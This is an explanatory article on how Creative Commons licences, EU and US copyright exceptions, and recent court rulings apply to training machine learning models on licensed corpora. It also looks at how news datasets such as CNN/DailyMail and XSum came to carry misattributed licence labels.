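# Creative Commons licences on machine learning corpora: what they permit, and what happens on reuse

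## What does a Creative Commons licence permit, and on what conditions?

Creative Commons licences are ready-made copyright permissions that an author or other owner attaches to a work so that anyone may reuse it on published terms. They date from 2002 and now cover tens of billions of works, according to *Sharing Openly, Sharing Globally*, a page by Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes them. Those works include many of the corpora behind today's AI systems. A corpus, or dataset, is a collection of text, speech or images prepared for training or testing machine learning models, often drawn from newspaper articles, parliamentary records or recordings by volunteers.

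Copyright gives the owner of an original work control over who may copy, distribute or adapt it. Anyone else needs the owner's permission, called a licence, unless the law makes an exception. Owners and users usually negotiate licences between themselves, but a Creative Commons licence offers the same terms to everybody in advance. The licence is not needed for uses that copyright does not restrict, and it gives no permission if the person who applied it does not own the work.

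### Six licences and one waiver

The six licences combine four elements, and their names list the ones that apply. BY (attribution) is in all of them and requires credit to the creator. SA (ShareAlike) requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence or a compatible one. NC (NonCommercial) prohibits uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This depends on the purpose of the use, so NC can permit some uses by companies and prohibit some by universities. ND (NoDerivatives) prohibits publishing adapted versions.

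| Tool | Share exact copies | Share adapted versions | Commercial use | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Yes | Credit |
| CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Credit; same or compatible licence on adaptations |
| CC BY-ND | Yes | No | Yes | Credit |
| CC BY-NC | Yes | Yes | No | Credit |
| CC BY-NC-SA | Yes | Yes | No | Credit; same or compatible licence on adaptations |
| CC BY-NC-ND | Yes | No | No | Credit |
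| CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

CC0 is a waiver, not a licence. An owner who applies it gives up copyright, database rights and related claims as far as the law allows. Because a court might hold the waiver ineffective, the text includes two fallbacks. In that case the owner grants an unconditional licence instead and, if that also fails, promises not to assert any remaining rights.

For databases meant for scholarly or scientific use, Creative Commons recommends against the NC and ND licences and suggests that owners consider CC0.

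### The grant, and when the conditions bind

The current version of the Creative Commons licences, 4.0, dates from November 2013. The full legal text of CC BY, *Attribution 4.0 International*, begins by defining a few terms, and most questions about corpora depend on those definitions. Licensed Material is the work, database or other material to which the licensor applied the licence. Licensed Rights are only the copyright and similar rights that apply to the user's activity and that the licensor has authority to license. A licence notice on a whole archive can therefore grant permission for only part of its contents.

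Section 2(a)(1) lets anyone copy the Licensed Material and Share all or part of it. Users may also make adaptations, which the licence calls Adapted Material, and may copy and Share those too. The permission is worldwide and royalty-free. It is also non-exclusive, so the owner of a CC BY-NC corpus can still sell someone else a commercial licence for it.

The grant is also "non-sublicensable", so someone who downloads a corpus and reposts it does not license it to others. Under section 2(a)(5), everyone who receives the copy automatically gets an offer from the original licensor on the original terms. The reposter may not add terms or technical locks that restrict the licensed rights. For example, a mirror site that made users click to accept a ban on commercial use before downloading a CC BY corpus would be in breach.

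Adapted Material is material that derives from the licensed work and in which the user has translated, altered, arranged, transformed or otherwise modified that work in a way that needs the owner's permission under copyright or a similar right. Whether permission is needed depends on national law, which is one reason lawyers disagree about whether annotating or merging a corpus produces Adapted Material. Technical changes needed to use the work in another medium or format never produce Adapted Material, so converting speech recordings from one audio format to another should be safe under any of the licences. Setting a licensed sound recording in time with moving images always produces Adapted Material.

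Most of a user's duties apply only when they Share the material, which means providing it to the public by any means that requires permission. Someone who Shares a CC BY work must keep the creator's name, the copyright and licence notices, the notice about warranties and a link to the source, where the licensor supplied them. They must also indicate whether they changed the work. They can meet these conditions in any reasonable manner, and one link to a page with the information may be enough.

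The NC element applies to every use that copyright or the database right restricts, whether or not the licensee publishes anything. For example, a company might copy a CC BY-SA corpus and a CC BY-NC corpus onto its own servers to build a product, in a country where that copying needs permission. It would have no licence conditions to meet yet for the BY-SA corpus, but its copying of the BY-NC corpus would already fall outside the licence.

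That example applies only if the copying needs permission. Under section 2(a)(2), the licence does not apply where an exception or limitation such as fair use covers the activity, so the user can ignore its conditions. Whether AI training falls under such an exception varies by country. The licence also does not apply to material that nobody owns. A user who takes only facts from a CC BY encyclopedia need not give credit for them, as long as the user does not copy their selection and arrangement. Creative Commons deliberately designed the licences this way, and contrasts them with the Open Database License, whose drafters meant it to bind users by contract even in places where no copyright or database right exists.

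### The database right

Copyright protects originality, and much of the material in a corpus has little. A table of who spoke when in a parliament may have taken a year to compile and check without containing one original sentence. EU law protects such work separately. *Open licensing and databases* describes two levels of protection: copyright for databases that are creative works, and a "sui generis" right (one of its own kind) for databases whose makers have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Directive 96/9/EC of 1996 established the second.

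Under the EU's database right, the maker of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. Courts have no fixed percentage for "substantial". They consider quality as well as quantity, and several small extractions can add up to a substantial one. Only a few countries outside the EU, including Korea and Mexico, have a similar right.

Section 4 of the 4.0 licences licenses the database right. A user may extract and reuse all of a CC BY database but must give credit when Sharing a substantial portion, even if copyright protects none of it. If a lab puts a substantial portion of a licensed database into a larger database in which it has its own database right, the larger database counts as Adapted Material, though its individual contents do not. If the source is SA, a lab that publishes the combined database must license it under SA, but need not extend SA to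 its rights in each text inside. If the source is ND, the lab may not publish the combined database.

Section 4 applies only where the database right exists, so a user in a country without that right can disregard it unless copyright also applies. But section 4 does apply to a European who later receives the data from that user, and the credit notices may be missing by then. Creative Commons therefore asks users in countries without the right to keep them anyway.

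Corpora under version 3.0 are still in circulation, and that version treated the database right quite differently. Creative Commons disliked the right and tried to neutralise it. Where only the database right applied, users never had to meet the licence conditions. The editions for EU countries licensed the right and waived the conditions. The general international edition did not mention the right, so users arguably needed separate permission. Creative Commons' *Version 4*, a record of the drafting decisions, concedes that the policy drove some data communities and governments away from the licences.

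### NoDerivatives before and after 4.0

The version number matters most for ND licences. Up to version 3.0, they gave no permission to create adaptations, whether published or not. Version 4.0 lets the user "produce and reproduce, but not Share" adaptations (CC BY-ND 4.0), so a researcher may modify a copy of a corpus under a 4.0 ND licence and keep it in-house.

According to Creative Commons' *4.0/Treatment of adaptations*, the 4.0 ND licences allow private adaptations mainly to clarify the status of those that arise briefly during text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The drafters considered a permission for mining alone but dropped it, partly because they found mining hard to define. They also thought the older ND licences already allowed most private uses, so by their account the practical change is small. A cautious user would still care about it, because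 if processing a 3.0 ND corpus creates an adaptation and no exception applies, the user needs the owner's permission. BY-NC-ND 4.0 allows the private adaptation, but only for non-commercial purposes, since NC applies to private use too.

The one-line summaries can mislead here. Creative Commons' overview of the six licences still describes ND as allowing no adaptations, which is stricter than the 4.0 legal code.

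### How long the permission lasts

A Creative Commons licence is irrevocable. The licensor can stop distributing the corpus or offer later copies on other terms, but anyone relying on the original licence may continue to do so until the copyright and similar rights expire. A developer can therefore keep using a CC BY corpus after its publisher removes the download page.

A user who breaches a Creative Commons licence loses it automatically and without notice, but other users keep theirs. Under version 4.0, the rights return automatically if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it, so a missing credit line that nobody noticed for two years can still be fixed in time. After the 30 days, only the licensor can reinstate the rights. Version 3.0 had no such window, and Creative Commons reports that some potential adopters stayed away because they feared permanently losing the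 right to use a work over an accidental breach. Even if the user fixes the breach in time, the licensor can still seek remedies for the period of violation.

### The three layers of a corpus

Suppose a university group collects 2,000 articles from a regional newspaper. Two freelance annotators mark every name of a person or place in them. The group then decides which articles to keep, splits them into a training set and a test set, saves everything in one file format and posts the archive online with the notice "CC BY 4.0".

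This corpus has three layers. The newspaper owns the source articles. The annotations belong to the freelancers unless they signed them over. The packaging, meaning the selection, division and files, is the group's own work, and the group also holds any database right it earned by its investment.

The rights a stranger gets from the notice depend on the rights the group obtained beforehand. If the group never asked the newspaper for permission, the stranger has a licence for the packaging and perhaps for the marks, but not for the articles, and can copy those only with the newspaper's consent or under a copyright exception. If the newspaper had published its articles under CC BY-NC, the stranger holds that licence directly from the newspaper, alongside the CC BY licence from the group. The CC BY notice on the archive does not permit commercial use of the articles.

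A licence on annotations also does not restrict the text they annotate. Suppose the articles are old enough to be out of copyright and the annotators release their marks under CC BY-NC. A company may remove the marks and use the text commercially, though it may owe the group credit under the database right if it republishes a substantial part of the collection in the EU.

The layers also differ in how much copyright protection they have. Articles are plainly original works. A mark recording that "Leiden" is the name of a place looks more like a fact, and if nobody owns it, using it requires no licence. A written summary or translation of the article is more likely to be protected. US courts found an alphabetical telephone directory too unoriginal for copyright, but held in *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today* (1991) that a directory of Chinese-American businesses qualified. In the same case,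 the court let a rival reuse hundreds of the directory's listings because the rival had sorted and arranged them differently. Creative Commons cites the case in its advice on data, and it suggests that copyright in the selection and arrangement of facts gives little protection in the US.

By default, a 4.0 licence on a database covers its structure, its contents and the database right, to the extent that the licensor holds them. This is confusing when the licensor does not own everything. Creative Commons advises a publisher who lacks permission for the contents to get it from their authors first, or to mark clearly which material the licence leaves out. For mixed collections, Open Data Commons, a project that publishes licences specifically for databases, recommends one licence for the database and another for its contents.

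### Nobody can license rights they do not hold

If the group in the example had no rights in the articles, its CC BY notice never applied to them. The licence's irrevocability does not help users, because the newspaper never granted a licence. The 30-day cure does not help either, because it only restores a permission that a user once had.

The licence texts put the risk on the user. Licensors offer the material as is, with no warranty that they own it or that using it won't infringe someone's rights, and the CC0 text has a similar disclaimer. Creative Commons removed licensors' warranties in version 2.0 and declined to restore them in 4.0 because it thought they would not solve the underlying problem and might well mislead users. Instead it put a preface above every licence, telling licensors to secure all necessary rights first and warning the public that other people may hold rights in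 the same material.

The Creative Commons 4.0 licences do not cover privacy, publicity or personality rights, except that licensors agree not to assert their own where this would block the permitted use. If a broadcaster releases a speech corpus of its interviews under CC BY 4.0, the licence does not waive the interviewees' rights.

Creative Commons does not check licence notices. Owners do not register with it when they use a licence, and it has no special knowledge of who has licensed which works. It advises an owner who finds an unauthorised licence on their work to contact the person who applied it and, if necessary, a lawyer.

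## When does training on licensed works need the licence at all?

A Creative Commons licence does not apply where a copyright exception permits the use, so a developer may not need the licence to train a model on a licensed work, even when the rightful owner applied it. Whether a company may train a chatbot on a CC BY-NC text therefore depends first on copyright law and only then on the licence.

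### Two steps, and a cautious shortcut

In 2025 Creative Commons published a primer on AI training that sets out this reasoning in two steps.

A developer needs the licence only for acts that require permission under copyright. Training usually involves copying, because somebody downloads the works, cleans them and stores them, and that copying needs either permission or an exception. The model may also contain copies of passages it has memorised, meaning that it can reproduce them. At present, people can detect memorisation only by finding outputs that closely resemble the original, so nobody can say in general how much a model has memorised. Creative Commons says that some memorisation does not infringe copyright.

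Step two, determining which licence terms the use triggers, matters only if the developer needs permission. The NonCommercial (NC) term applies from the first copy, and the others apply only on public sharing.

Suppose a company trains a model on four texts under Creative Commons 4.0 licences, one each with the BY, SA, NC and ND terms, in a country where no copyright exception covers the training. If it keeps the model in-house, it doesn't have to give credit for the BY text or license anything under SA, and it may use the ND text. Only its use of the NC text infringes copyright. If it then publishes the model, the BY, SA and ND terms could also apply, provided the model counts as a copy or adaptation of the texts.

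The same primer also gives simpler instructions for developers who want to minimise risk. They assume that copyright applies everywhere and that the licence terms apply as broadly as anyone might argue.

| Term | Cautious advice | Legal analysis, if permission is needed |
|---|---|---|
| BY | Give credit, for example by a link to the dataset's source | Give credit when publicly sharing the work or an adaptation |
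| SA | Release models and outputs based on the work under the same licence | Use the same licence when publicly sharing an adaptation |
| NC | No commercial purpose at any stage, from copying to release | No commercial purpose in any use that needs permission |
| ND | Do not train on the work | Do not publicly share an adaptation |

Creative Commons acknowledges that the cautious advice is likely to lead to "overcompliance" with both copyright law and the licences. The advice makes sense for a developer who plans to release a model worldwide and cannot research the law of every country. But if everyone followed it, an author who gave some permission would, oddly, have more control than a publisher who gave none. A developer would exclude an article under CC BY-ND, yet rely on an exception to train on a newspaper article whose publisher had licensed nothing.

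### The two EU exceptions

In the EU, step one depends mostly on two articles of the copyright directive of April 2019, Directive 2019/790. Both cover text and data mining, which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Both permit copying works and extracting data from databases protected by the EU database right.

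Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, for example through a subscription or because the works are freely available online. They may keep their copies for research, including to verify results, if they store them securely. Owners cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes contract terms that forbid such mining unenforceable.

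Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works for any purpose. It also requires lawful access, and the miner may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Unlike Article 3, it does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. The reservation must be made "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in machine-readable form.

The directive's recitals, which state its purpose, help explain the difference. Legislators thought mining by research institutions would do owners minimal harm, and told member states not to provide compensation for it. A right to refuse would also have forced a university with a million articles to check each one for a reservation, bringing back the problem Article 3 was meant to solve. Article 4 covers businesses that might otherwise pay for access, and the opt-out lets owners keep that market. Once an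 owner opts out, a company needs a licence again.

Neither article permits the miner to publish the works. A research group may copy 2,000 newspaper articles to train a model under Article 3, but it needs the newspaper's permission or some other exception to post them in a public corpus. So corpus publishers often need a licence for material that others could train on without one.

Lawful access is usually easy to show for Creative Commons works, since the owner has typically put them online for anyone to read. Lawful access is less clear when someone else has uploaded the work under a false licence notice.

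### Is a Creative Commons licence an opt-out?

In a 2021 statement on Article 4, Creative Commons said that nobody should read its licences as a reservation of rights under that article. On that view, choosing CC BY-NC does not reserve commercial mining, though an author might assume it does. The legal text supports this, since it would be strange if a licence that gives way to exceptions also removed one.

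The reading in the 2021 statement seems the better one, because NC does not mention mining and limits only the permission that the licence gives. But the statement would not bind a court. A court might find an express reservation in the right format, because the NC licensor has told the public that commercial use is not allowed and Creative Commons supplies machine-readable code that carries this information.

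Licensors can still opt out separately, for example through a site's robots.txt file, which contains instructions for automated crawlers. An opt-out matters far more for NC works than for works under other CC licences, at least as long as the developer publishes nothing. If the owner of a CC BY text opts out, a company loses the exception but can still rely on the licence, which permits copying for any purpose and requires credit only when the text is shared. If the text is CC BY-NC, the company has neither the exception nor a licence for commercial copying.

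### Kneschke v LAION

German courts have tested both exceptions on a dataset that many developers have used to train image generators. LAION, a German non-profit association, published 5.85 billion pairs of image links and descriptions free of charge. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a court press release translated by the picture-industry association CEPIC, describes how LAION made the dataset. LAION took web addresses and descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded each image and used software to check whether the description matched. It discarded poor matches and published only the links and descriptions of the rest, not the images.

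In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website. The agency's English-language terms prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site. Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying his photograph. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case in September 2024, relying on the research exception, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025.

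The appeal court agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission but found that both exceptions covered the copy. It reasoned that checking whether an image fits its description is an automated analysis that yields information, so the general exception applied whether or not later training would also count as mining.

On the research exception, the court accepted that LAION was a research organisation because it was non-profit and gave its results away. The court also treated building the dataset as research, since it was a methodical and verifiable process aimed at future knowledge, even though commercial developers could use the result. This generous reading helps anyone who publishes an open corpus, but it does not cover the corpus's users. A company that follows the links and downloads the images makes its own copies, and unless it is itself a research organisation, it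 needs the general exception or the owners' permission.

The two Hamburg courts disagreed about the agency's notice. The regional court had suggested, without having to decide the point, that a reservation in ordinary language is generally enough because software can interpret it. One of the directive's recitals gives this view some support by listing a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means. The appeal court required a reservation to be in a form that lets an automated process recognise it and leave the work out. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the court relied on the German legislature's aim that mining of online content should be able to run automatically. Kneschke had not shown that the notice met that standard in 2021.

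It is doubtful that this helps developers much now. *LAION Round 2* (2025), by Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, points out that the court judged machine-readability by the technology available at the time of the copying. Language models that could read a website's terms were not widely available in 2021 but are now, so a court might well reach a different result on a download made in 2025. The court also noted that the agency's notice did not mention mining, so software would have had to work out whether the ban included it. That reasoning counts against treating a bare NC licence as an opt-out.

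Courts elsewhere in the EU have also differed on how rights must be reserved. According to Keller, an Amsterdam court ruled in late 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, while a Danish court in October 2025 accepted a scraping ban in a web page's data policy. Neither case concerned AI training. Several groups are working on standard signals for reserving rights, but in December 2025 Keller found little agreement on their vocabulary.

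Kneschke appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the case concerned only the making of the dataset. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption is not data mining, because mining means evaluating large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. Koch added that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which would delay a final judgment. Zeitgeistish's article *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the decision, but the court could refer the case that day instead of giving a final judgment.

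### Does the general exception reach training itself?

LAION made its copies before any training took place. Open Future describes them as inputs to an already trained model that checked the captions. So a developer cannot infer from the Hamburg judgment that copying text to train a language model is also mining.

A month before the Hamburg judgment, the Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in LG München I (2025), a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, the German society that manages music rights. The court held that the general exception covers copying to compile training material but not copying during training, because copying during training does more than prepare for mining. Its reasoning is tied to memorisation, as it treated lyrics retained in the model as copies. If other courts follow it, a company could collect CC BY-NC texts under Article 4 and still need permission for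 copies it makes during training.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, a senior adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since taken the opposite view in an opinion of 3 November 2026 that the judges are free to reject. The case began when Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. It asked whether training on press publications falls within the publisher's right to control copying and, if so, whether the mining exception permits it.

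The Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises Advocate General Szpunar's advice that, as a general rule, the mining exception allows the free use of protected works to train a large language model. He gave this answer for completeness, having told the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible because they were hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the special right of press publishers covers "online use", which does not include training.

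Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concludes that training does reproduce protected works, so a developer cannot rely on the claim that it copies nothing. He then finds that the wording, context and purpose of the exception bring training within it. He sees no reason to read the exception more narrowly under the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner.

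Szpunar's view would favour developers, but it is weak authority for now. He warned that on the hypothetical questions he would sometimes express only a provisional view. If the Court declines to answer those questions, as he recommends, the disagreement with the Munich court would remain. Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had called the reference "factually murky" and urged the judges to be cautious. The judges began deliberating in November 2026 and had not given judgment by early December.

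Even if the Court adopts Szpunar's reading, a developer relying on Article 4 would still need lawful access and have to respect opt-outs.

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no general exception for text and data mining and no statutory opt-out. A developer without a licence relies on fair use, which courts assess by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character.

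In June 2025, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training language models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup found that this was not fair use. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) highlights his contrast between that library and Google's book-scanning project. Google and the university libraries had gone to great lengths to keep their copies secure, while Anthropic's library had no internal controls limiting access and use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

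In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but much more reluctantly. Thirteen authors had sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Chhabria thought the strongest argument against such training was that a model could flood the market with competing works and reduce sales of the originals. The authors lost because they had barely raised this argument and offered no meaningful evidence for it. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors.

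The two judges disagreed about how much weight to give that kind of competition. Alsup said objecting to it was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a lot of competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can generate countless works. Neither judge would count lost fees for AI training licences as market harm, which matters for NC licensors.

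The Third Circuit ruled against the AI developer Ross in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. This was the first appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the relevant passage. Ross wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

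The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The appeal court affirmed, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose.

The Ross case is relevant to corpus builders because it concerned annotations on text that was free to use. Nobody owned the judicial opinions, but paid editors had written the headnotes. Copying the headnotes for training was an infringement even though Ross's search engine never displayed them.

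Both sides of the wider dispute reacted strongly to the ruling. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which favours broad access to knowledge, criticised the ruling on both fair use and merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

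Ross lost even though its product returned only public-domain text, which is worrying for a company whose model writes text that competes with its sources. But a general chatbot competes less obviously with the works it learned from than Ross did with Westlaw, and the judges in both 2025 California cases found its purpose highly transformative. The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind courts in California.

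Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against fair use, but the California judges refused to count that kind of harm. An owner who publishes under CC BY-NC and sells commercial licences separately would have a much better case under his approach than under theirs.

### One CC BY-NC article, three developers

Suppose a regional newspaper posts an article on its website under CC BY-NC 4.0, with no paywall and no other notice. Three developers want to train a language model on it.

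A university in the Netherlands can copy a newspaper article under Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive without relying on the article's Creative Commons licence, even if the newspaper has reserved its rights. If the article has a non-commercial licence, that would also permit the copying, provided the university's purpose is non-commercial. The licence is useful if the university wants to publish a corpus that includes the article, since Article 3 does not cover publication. The university may then post the article for non-commercial purposes with credit to the newspaper.

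A company in Germany has to rely on Article 4. If Szpunar is right, it may copy the article and train on it for profit without permission, so NC does not apply. If the Munich court is right, the company may collect the article but needs permission for copies made in training, which the NC licence does not give. If the newspaper adds a valid opt-out to its robots.txt file, the company needs permission even to collect the article, so it must buy a licence or leave the article out. If the newspaper states its opt-out only in the site's written terms, the company would be taking a risk by relying on the Hamburg judgment, which concerned the technology of 2021.

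A company in the United States that trains a commercial model on an NC-licensed article has to rely on fair use. Its position is fairly good if it is building a general-purpose model, and it helps that, unlike Anthropic, it took the article from the publisher's own site rather than a pirate library. Its position is much weaker if the product is a local news service meant to replace the newspaper, since that resembles what Ross did. If fair use fails, the NC licence is no defence. A CC BY licence would have given the company permission to copy however a court ruled on fair use, so it still protects a developer if the fair use defence fails.

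The American company may also have to consider European law if it sells its model in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, and its recitals say that this applies wherever the training took place. In July 2026, in a case about a music generator, the Munich regional court ordered the defendant to stop copying listed songs for training without the claimant's consent, including on US territory (LG München I, 2026). Each violation can cost the defendant up to €250,000.

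## Who can license a corpus made from news?

The copyright exceptions that may let a developer train on newspaper articles do not let anyone republish them, so a group that wants to post a news corpus usually needs permission from the copyright owners. There are often several owners, because a single edition of a newspaper can contain work by staff, freelancers and news agencies.

In the US and the UK, a newspaper normally owns the copyright in what its staff journalists write on the job. In Germany the journalist remains the author, and the publisher gets its rights through the employment contract. Freelancers keep their copyright unless they sign it away, and many only give a paper permission to run the piece. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court sided with freelancers whose articles publishers had placed in databases such as LexisNexis. US law lets a publisher reissue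 a whole edition without asking its freelancers again, but the databases offered each article on its own. A corpus that stores one article per record looks much more like those databases than a newspaper.

News agencies such as Reuters license their reports to subscribers, and a subscriber generally cannot pass that permission on. So a newspaper that wants to release its archive under CC BY may be unable to license the agency reports in it.

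Copyright protects the wording of a news report, not the facts in it, so anyone may read 1,000 crime reports and publish a table of dates, places and charges. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish press-clipping service, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

### What the EU press publishers' right adds

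Under the 2019 copyright directive, press publishers established in an EU member state have a right of their own, on top of any copyright they get from journalists. Article 15 (full text in the legal database IPPT) lets them authorise or prohibit the online copying and publication of their press publications by "information society service providers", which roughly means online businesses. That would normally include a company that runs a chatbot or a dataset platform, but might not include a university that gives a corpus away.

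The press publishers' right does not cover hyperlinks, individual words, "very short extracts", or private and non-commercial uses by individuals. COMMUNIA's *TL;DR Article 15*, a guide from an association that defends the public domain, also excludes the facts in an article and uses that a copyright exception permits. Scientific publications and blogs get no protection. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General Szpunar took the same view of facts in his opinion in the Like Company case, reasoning that the right exists to protect the investment in a publication and does not give publishers a monopoly on the news itself.

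The right also lasts only two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication, so an article published in March 2024 is covered until the end of 2026. Articles first published before 6 June 2019 were never covered. The right therefore makes no difference to the best-known news corpora, whose articles date from 2007 to 2019, but ordinary copyright in those articles lasts for decades.

Two features of the right help open licensing. If a newspaper runs a piece under a non-exclusive licence, it cannot use Article 15 against other people who have permission to use that piece. All Creative Commons licences are non-exclusive, so a newspaper that reprints a scientist's CC BY essay cannot stop a company from copying the essay under the same licence. Publishers can also waive payment. In *Meta v. AGCOM*, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld in principle an Italian scheme of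 fair compensation for publishers (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23*, 2026). According to Di Giorgi (2026), this was the first judgment on Article 15. One condition was that publishers can refuse permission or grant it free of charge. Without that condition, a country could have made online services pay for articles that the publisher had released under CC BY.

A publisher that applies a version 4.0 licence probably licenses this right as well, since the 4.0 text covers rights closely related to copyright.

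### Scraped articles under an open label

Many researchers have used CNN/DailyMail to train and test systems that summarise text. Its history shows how an open licence label can end up on articles whose owners never licensed them. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published *rc-data*, a script that downloads CNN and Daily Mail stories from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. DeepMind did not publish the stories. It put the script under Apache-2.0, a software licence, as Ecosyste.ms' *Question Answering Corpus* records.

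Kyunghyun Cho of New York University then ran the script and posted the output. In *DeepMind Q&A Data*, Cho wrote that he understood why DeepMind had not put the dataset online, and that he wanted to save others the hours it took to generate. The download page offers roughly 90,000 CNN and 197,000 Daily Mail documents and states no licence. In its instructions, DeepMind directs users to that page if the script fails.

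Today most people probably get the corpus from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. Its copy contains the full text of just over 300,000 articles and is labelled Apache-2.0. Google's TensorFlow catalogue lists the same data, under the name *cnn_dailymail*, as having "No known license". The Apache label is most likely there because somebody applied the script's licence to the articles. DeepMind could license its code, but it had no rights in CNN's journalism. It had no rights in the summaries either, because they are the "highlights" that the articles' own authors wrote for the two websites.

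XSum has an even stranger set of labels. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh built it from about 227,000 BBC articles, using each article's first sentence as its summary. Users originally had to fetch the articles themselves with a script, as TensorFlow still instructs them to do. Several full-text copies now exist on Hugging Face, with different licences:

- The Edinburgh group's card, Hugging Face's *Extreme Summarization (XSum)*, gives the licence as "unknown".
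- GEM, a benchmark for text generation, put CC BY-SA 4.0 on its copy. Its stated justification is that the data's copyright licence allows this reuse.
- A third copy has the label CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, but further down its card is the line "non-commercial licence: MIT". That is a contradiction, since the MIT licence permits commercial use.

The third card is titled *Dataset Card for SAMSum Corpus*, but SAMSum is a different dataset, made of chat dialogues. The card also calls the BBC articles "conversations". Its maker probably copied another dataset's card and kept the licence. None of the three cards mentions permission from the BBC.

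A licence is valid only if someone with the right to grant it has done so, however restrictive its terms. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "XL-Sum"* applies CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 to BBC articles in more than 40 languages. Without the BBC's agreement, that label doesn't give even non-commercial users a licence for the articles.

Some scrapers look for permission. For *Dataset for Automatic Summarization of Russian News* (2020), a researcher looked for a source with no legal obstacles to publication, but found that many news agencies expressly restricted it and tended not to answer letters. The researcher chose Gazeta.ru, whose website explicitly allowed non-commercial use. This is real permission from the publisher, but a company could not rely on it for commercial use, and "use" does not clearly include republishing every article since the site's foundation.

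### Links, scripts and annotations without the articles

Other groups avoid the problem by not distributing the articles. *MLSUM* (2020) collects articles and summaries from newspapers in several languages, including France's *Le Monde*, but provides only the web addresses and the code to rebuild the corpus. The stated reason is that the articles are copyrighted and redistributing them might infringe the publishers' rights. The addresses point to fixed snapshots, so the text should stay the same even if a newspaper later edits its page.

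The download for Microsoft's *NewsQA Dataset* contains only questions and answers about CNN articles, and Microsoft refers users to the DeepMind data for the articles themselves. Microsoft used the articles with CNN's permission, and its notice states that CNN waives no rights in them. That permission went to Microsoft, so it does not cover a company that downloads the articles from the DeepMind data.

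This approach protects the corpus publisher much better than the user. As with LAION's image links, everyone who runs the script makes copies that need an exception or a licence. The publisher can still infringe, however. In *GS Media* (2016), the Court of Justice held that linking to a work that someone else had put online without consent can infringe if the person linking knew or should have known about the lack of consent. The court presumed that knowledge where the link was for profit, so a commercial lab that published links to pirated copies of paywalled articles would be exposed to liability.

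The practical cost is that pages vanish, so two labs that run the same script a year apart may end up with different corpora.

### "Packaging only" licences on web corpora

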